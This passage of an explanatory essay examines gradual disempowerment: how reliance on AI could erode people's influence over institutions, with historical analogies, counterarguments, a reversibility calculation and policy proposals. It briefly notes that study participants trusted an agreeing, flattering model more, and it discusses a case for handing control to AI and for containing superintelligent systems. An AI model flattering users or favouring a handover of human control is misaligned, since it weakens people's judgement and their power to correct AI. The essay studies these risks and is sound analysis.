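Designers can build on this by having AI help people reach their own conclusions, as the Socratic moral assistant would. In Sharma and colleagues' lowest-risk category, an AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. If the widower asked whether he should move, such an assistant might ask what he would miss, tell him how people in a similar position had fared, and remind him in October of what he said he wanted in May. This could also build the skills that Vallor feared people would lose. She thought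 that technology might do this, and called it moral upskilling.

Questions can also steer people. "Wouldn't you be happier with some company?" is a leading question, and an assistant that asks only about loneliness will get a different answer from one that also asks about the garden. The widower would be better protected if he could see which considerations the assistant had left out, or ask a second assistant from a different supplier about the same decision.

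Questioning people isn't always kind, either. Sharma and colleagues note that someone in an acute crisis needs help with immediate safety first, and that trying to strengthen their independence could delay that help. For ordinary decisions, the bigger problem may be that people won't use an assistant that questions them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study put more trust in the model that agreed with them and were more willing to use it again, so a supplier whose assistant asked awkward questions could easily lose customers to one whose assistant didn't.

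## Would people keep the power to act on their judgement?

Competition could affect people's power to act on their judgement, as well as which assistant they buy. Suppose every resident of a town used an assistant that asked good questions, and they all came to the council knowing what kind of town they wanted. Their views would matter only if the council listened. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions might stop listening even if no rights were repealed and no agent disobeyed. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society through many separate decisions to rely on AI.

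### How people could lose influence without a revolt

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well, partly because they needed people's work, taxes, consent and attention.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better alternative to people in nearly every role.
3. Organisations that keep people in those roles anyway will lose ground to organisations that don't.
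4. Once organisations no longer need people, they are under much less pressure to serve them.
5. Each loss of influence makes the others worse.
6. So people could permanently lose their influence over society, even if every AI system does what its operator wants.

The hospital can't ignore its nurses now. If forty of them threaten to leave over the night shifts, the board finds the money to change the shifts. If machines did most of the nursing, the same forty could leave and the board might hardly notice. The council has a similar reason to care about jobs, because residents pay their taxes out of their wages.

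The pressure on culture is less obvious. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disagrees with much of the argument but praises its point that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and so alive, to last. If machines did the work and also wrote most of the songs and stories, ideas could spread widely even if they harmed the people who adopted them.

The fifth step connects these losses. Suppose the company that runs the town's agents comes to pay most of the town's taxes. Councillors will be slow to regulate it, and it can afford campaigns that make automation popular. Looser rules then let it replace more workers, who then have less money for a campaign of their own.

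### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Being needed is not enough to protect people, because their work gives them power only if they can withhold it. Slave owners in the American South depended on the work of the people they enslaved and gave them no say.

People can also keep their protection without being needed. Pensioners do no paid work, but they keep their homes and votes, and many governments are afraid to upset them. This is partly because workers expect to grow old themselves and have parents they love. Since machines won't become human, those reasons would protect people less in a society run by machines.

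The history of the Scottish Highlands is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Clan chiefs once wanted many tenants because tenants could fight for them. After the British government broke the clans' military power in the 1740s, landlords increasingly valued land for its rent, and over the next century they evicted thousands of families, often to make room for sheep. The tenants had no secure right to stay. Many of their descendants won that right in 1886, after rent strikes, land raids and an extension of the vote. So people can lose protection when they stop being useful, but they can sometimes win it back if they have other kinds of power.

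*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, compares the future to states that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens, and the same could happen to a government funded by taxes from AI companies. The paper overstates its case when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments provide for their citizens fairly well but give them little say, which is arguably closer to what the town should fear. Norway is also rich in oil but has remained a healthy democracy, probably because it already was one when it found the oil. Its example suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them if they are strong before that need disappears.

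A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, points out that the argument assumes institutions today serve people well enough for mistakes to get corrected. If they don't, people have less influence to lose, but they may also be less able to notice or respond to a further decline.

### Would AI remove the need?

People would keep some bargaining power as long as machines couldn't replace them in work that mattered. Bales accepts in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI could disempower people in various ways. But he finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

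People could start to lose the power to act on their judgement before AI replaces anyone completely. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI. The market may reward those teams for working faster even if what they produce doesn't reflect their human members' values. British MPs already appear to use AI to help write speeches. An MP who relied on it heavily could speak more often than her rivals while saying less of what she thinks.

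People might also live well without being needed if they owned shares in the companies that run the agents, because they could live on the dividends. But it would matter a good deal which shares they held. Suppose businesses run by people make up 90% of an economy and grow by 2% a year, while fully automated businesses make up 10% and grow by 10% a year. After 30 years the businesses run by people are 81% bigger but have fallen to 48% of the economy, and after 50 years they have fallen to 17%. Somebody who owned only businesses run by people would be richer but have much less influence, because those businesses would be a much smaller part of the economy.

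She could avoid this by owning a share of everything, though that is hard when the most important companies are new and don't sell shares to the public. Residents with no savings would have nothing to invest.

Owners also need someone to enforce their rights. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepted that people might keep their property, since keeping them alive would be very cheap. He was still frightened by the prospect of being a "useless head of state" in a giant machine economy that he didn't understand. British monarchs, for example, have approved every bill passed by Parliament since 1708, though no law ever took away their right to refuse. Voters could likewise go on approving budgets that they had no practical way to reject.

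### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues say little about people fighting back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this makes the smooth decline they describe implausible. In their account, the feedback between economy, culture and state only makes things worse, but real societies also react against changes they dislike. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots two decades later, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI.

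Jedlička expects several futures to branch off from one another, with results that differ between countries. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb the loss of jobs better than the United States. Early choices can also become hard to change, as when a British law of 1846 settled a long fight over the width of railway tracks.

People may act before AI is powerful enough to replace them. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that machines are about to take over could lead people to restrict AI or to speed it up. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI development.

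He accepts that resistance may fail. The machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and some people will side with AI because their jobs depend on it or they have grown attached to it. A government that crushed a revolt could also entrench the arrangements people were revolting against. He thinks people could still lose control permanently.

Jedlička's best recent example, the writers' strike, also supports Kulveit and colleagues in one respect. The writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed them, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on anyone. Revolts could become less effective too. The Russian tsar fell in 1917 after soldiers refused to go on firing at crowds, but a government guarded by machines might never face such a refusal. People would probably still resist, but their resistance seems much more likely to succeed before they lose their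 jobs than afterwards.

People could act too late to keep this power if nothing dramatic prompts them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, imagines governments rushing to help industries that visibly collapse while people's overall role in the economy shrinks unnoticed. In this scenario, elections continue, but representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. This is speculation about the next few decades, but most councils do find money faster for a flooded street than for a pension fund that is slowly running out of money.

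AI could also give citizens more power. An assistant could read every planning application, warn residents about the ones that affect them, and help them organise. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that AI could gradually concentrate power in a small elite. She favours AI tools that help people make sense of the world, and wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems so that they can check each other.

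These tools would help most if residents' assistants were about as good as the company's. If the company could afford a thousand times more computing than residents could, they might understand their position perfectly and still lose every negotiation. Knowing what is happening also gives people power only if they can vote, sue or strike in response. Better tools can't replace those rights, but they are a good reason to protect them.

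### Is human influence already falling?

There is very little direct evidence either way. Nobody appears to have measured whether governments or companies pay less attention to people as they use more AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of large companies and public agencies that AI mostly controls.

The closest thing to a trend concerns individuals. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations on which users had sent feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The proportion with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. They don't know whether this is because different people started sending feedback, because users came to trust AI with more, or for some other reason. The rise also doesn't show that people are losing political influence, since someone can take a chatbot's advice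 about her sister and still have as much influence over her government as before.

Recent elections are some evidence that voters still have power. Reisman (2026), in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*, interprets the American midterms of November 2026 as a mandate to change course on AI. He says voters chose candidates they expected to put people before technology companies and to regulate AI and data centres more firmly. But he has long campaigned for such a change, and people vote for many reasons. The laws that the winners pass will be better evidence of voters' power than the election results.

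The lack of a measured decline in people's influence is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they expect influence to fall as organisations stop needing people, and most organisations still need them. This also makes the argument hard to test before it is too late to act on the result. Estimates of the risk are therefore mostly personal judgements. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts the risk at about a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or by a small group taking power.

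### Why reversibility matters more than the share of work

If agents ran 90% of a town's services, whether its residents had lost control would depend on what they could still change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define effective human agency as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI works. This doesn't require them to supervise every action or understand every component. On this account, disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have lost this influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

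A simple calculation shows why the second condition matters so much. Suppose an arrangement turns out badly and does harm each year in proportion to s, the share of the town's work that agents do, until residents reverse it. If they have a probability q of reversing it in any year, it lasts 1/q years on average, so the expected harm is

s / q.

In one town, agents do 90% of the work, but residents can vote to dismiss them, so q is 0.5. The expected harm is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. In another, agents do 30% of the work, but nobody else can operate the hospital's records, so q is 0.05. The expected harm is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, more than three times as much. Because the share of work cannot exceed 1, only the time a mistake lasts can make the expected harm grow without limit.

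As agents take over more of the work, fewer people remember how to do it, and the decision to automate becomes harder to reverse. A town that automates 90% of its services therefore has to make a deliberate effort to stay able to take them back.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A town that handed everything to one emergency manager for a month would have little influence during that month, but might be in no danger of losing it permanently. They represent present influence on a scale from 0 to 1, though they stress that nobody has calibrated it. They also put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who claims that a loss is permanent. Showing that people have delegated a great deal, or that they have failed to recover their influence by a certain date, isn't enough.

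Once a year, the town could test whether it can still act on its own judgement. It could run the hospital rota for a week without agents, change one of the agents' goals to see whether their plans change too, and let a few nurses appeal against their shifts. If a week without agents would put patients in danger, the council has little practical power to dismiss the agents, even though it has the legal right.

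### What people could do, and what it would cost

Competition makes it more expensive to keep choices open. A hospital has to pay to keep staff who can still draw up a rota by hand, while the hospital in the next town may save money by doing without them. Each of the main proposals for keeping people in charge faces a version of this problem.

**Humanist superintelligence.** In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, says he wants to build systems that far exceed people in particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy, but have limited autonomy and remain "subordinate" and "controllable". His best reason is that nobody can show how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter. Every laboratory and government would have to keep such systems under control forever.

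Suleyman is willing to give up some AI capability to keep humans in control, which he called a "very tough tradeoff" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). For example, AI systems would have to work in language that people understand, although today's models calculate with long lists of numbers. Suleyman admits that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. Some supporters of rapid progress object that any slowdown will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

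The commercial cost of keeping AI systems under control may be smaller than it looks. Albergotti thinks many of Microsoft's business customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. But controlling each system doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult medical cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors at best. A hospital could keep such a system completely under control and still need far fewer doctors. Suleyman wants AI to support human roles, not remove them, but limits on its autonomy don't guarantee that.

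The Pro-Human AI Coalition, launched in 2026, has more than 50 member organisations across four continents by its own count, and more than 60 by Reisman's. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. It argues that a handful of companies are making choices that will affect generations, and that no single organisation can change their direction. Members plan to coordinate policy, design safe, open and fair AI systems, and work with countries other than the United States and China. They also hope to create demand for better products.

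That demand would matter because an assistant designed to make workers more capable has to compete with one that lets their employer do without them. Reisman, who supports the coalition, adds that such efforts have so far been fragmented and short of money, and that reform can happen only as fast as people can act. Companies can release several new models in the time it takes fifty organisations to agree on a policy.

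**Changing the incentives.** Besides measuring human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring that people make critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue they generate. They also suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests. These measures address the reason organisations might stop serving people. But most of them put their adopters at a disadvantage that grows as AI improves, so they would need wide international agreement to last.

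*Position* recommends a token tax, which would charge for the small units of text that AI models process, and says governments should pass it while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. The tax could fund payments to people who had lost their wages, but it wouldn't restore the power their work had given them, because a government that relied on the tax for revenue would have the dependence on AI companies that the paper warns about. The town would also need to protect residents' votes and their right to the money.

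Some people would accept a handover to AI that shares human values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such a handover could be very good, and that refusing it could be a serious mistake. If AI would cure diseases or prevent wars that human governments could not, people who insisted on staying in charge would be responsible for many deaths. The notes also suggest that people may not need to solve every problem in advance, since they might deal with problems as they appear.

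A handover seems to fit competition better than the other proposals, because it doesn't require anybody to hold a capable machine back. But machines would still compete once they were in charge. Those that spent land and energy on people would be at a disadvantage against those that spent less, so the kind ones would need some way to make the others spend as much. A complete handover is also the hardest choice to reverse if the machines turn out less kind than people thought. The town could hand over one service at a time and keep the means to take it back, but then its residents would still make the final decisions, and would have to pay to maintain those means.

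Some people don't welcome a handover but think it is unavoidable because anyone who holds out will lose to those who don't. Ball rejects this view in defending human primacy. The pressure is real, though countries have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that would have given each of them an advantage. Believing that a handover is unavoidable can also help bring it about, as with the run on the sound bank, if people who believe it stop training nurses to work without the agents.
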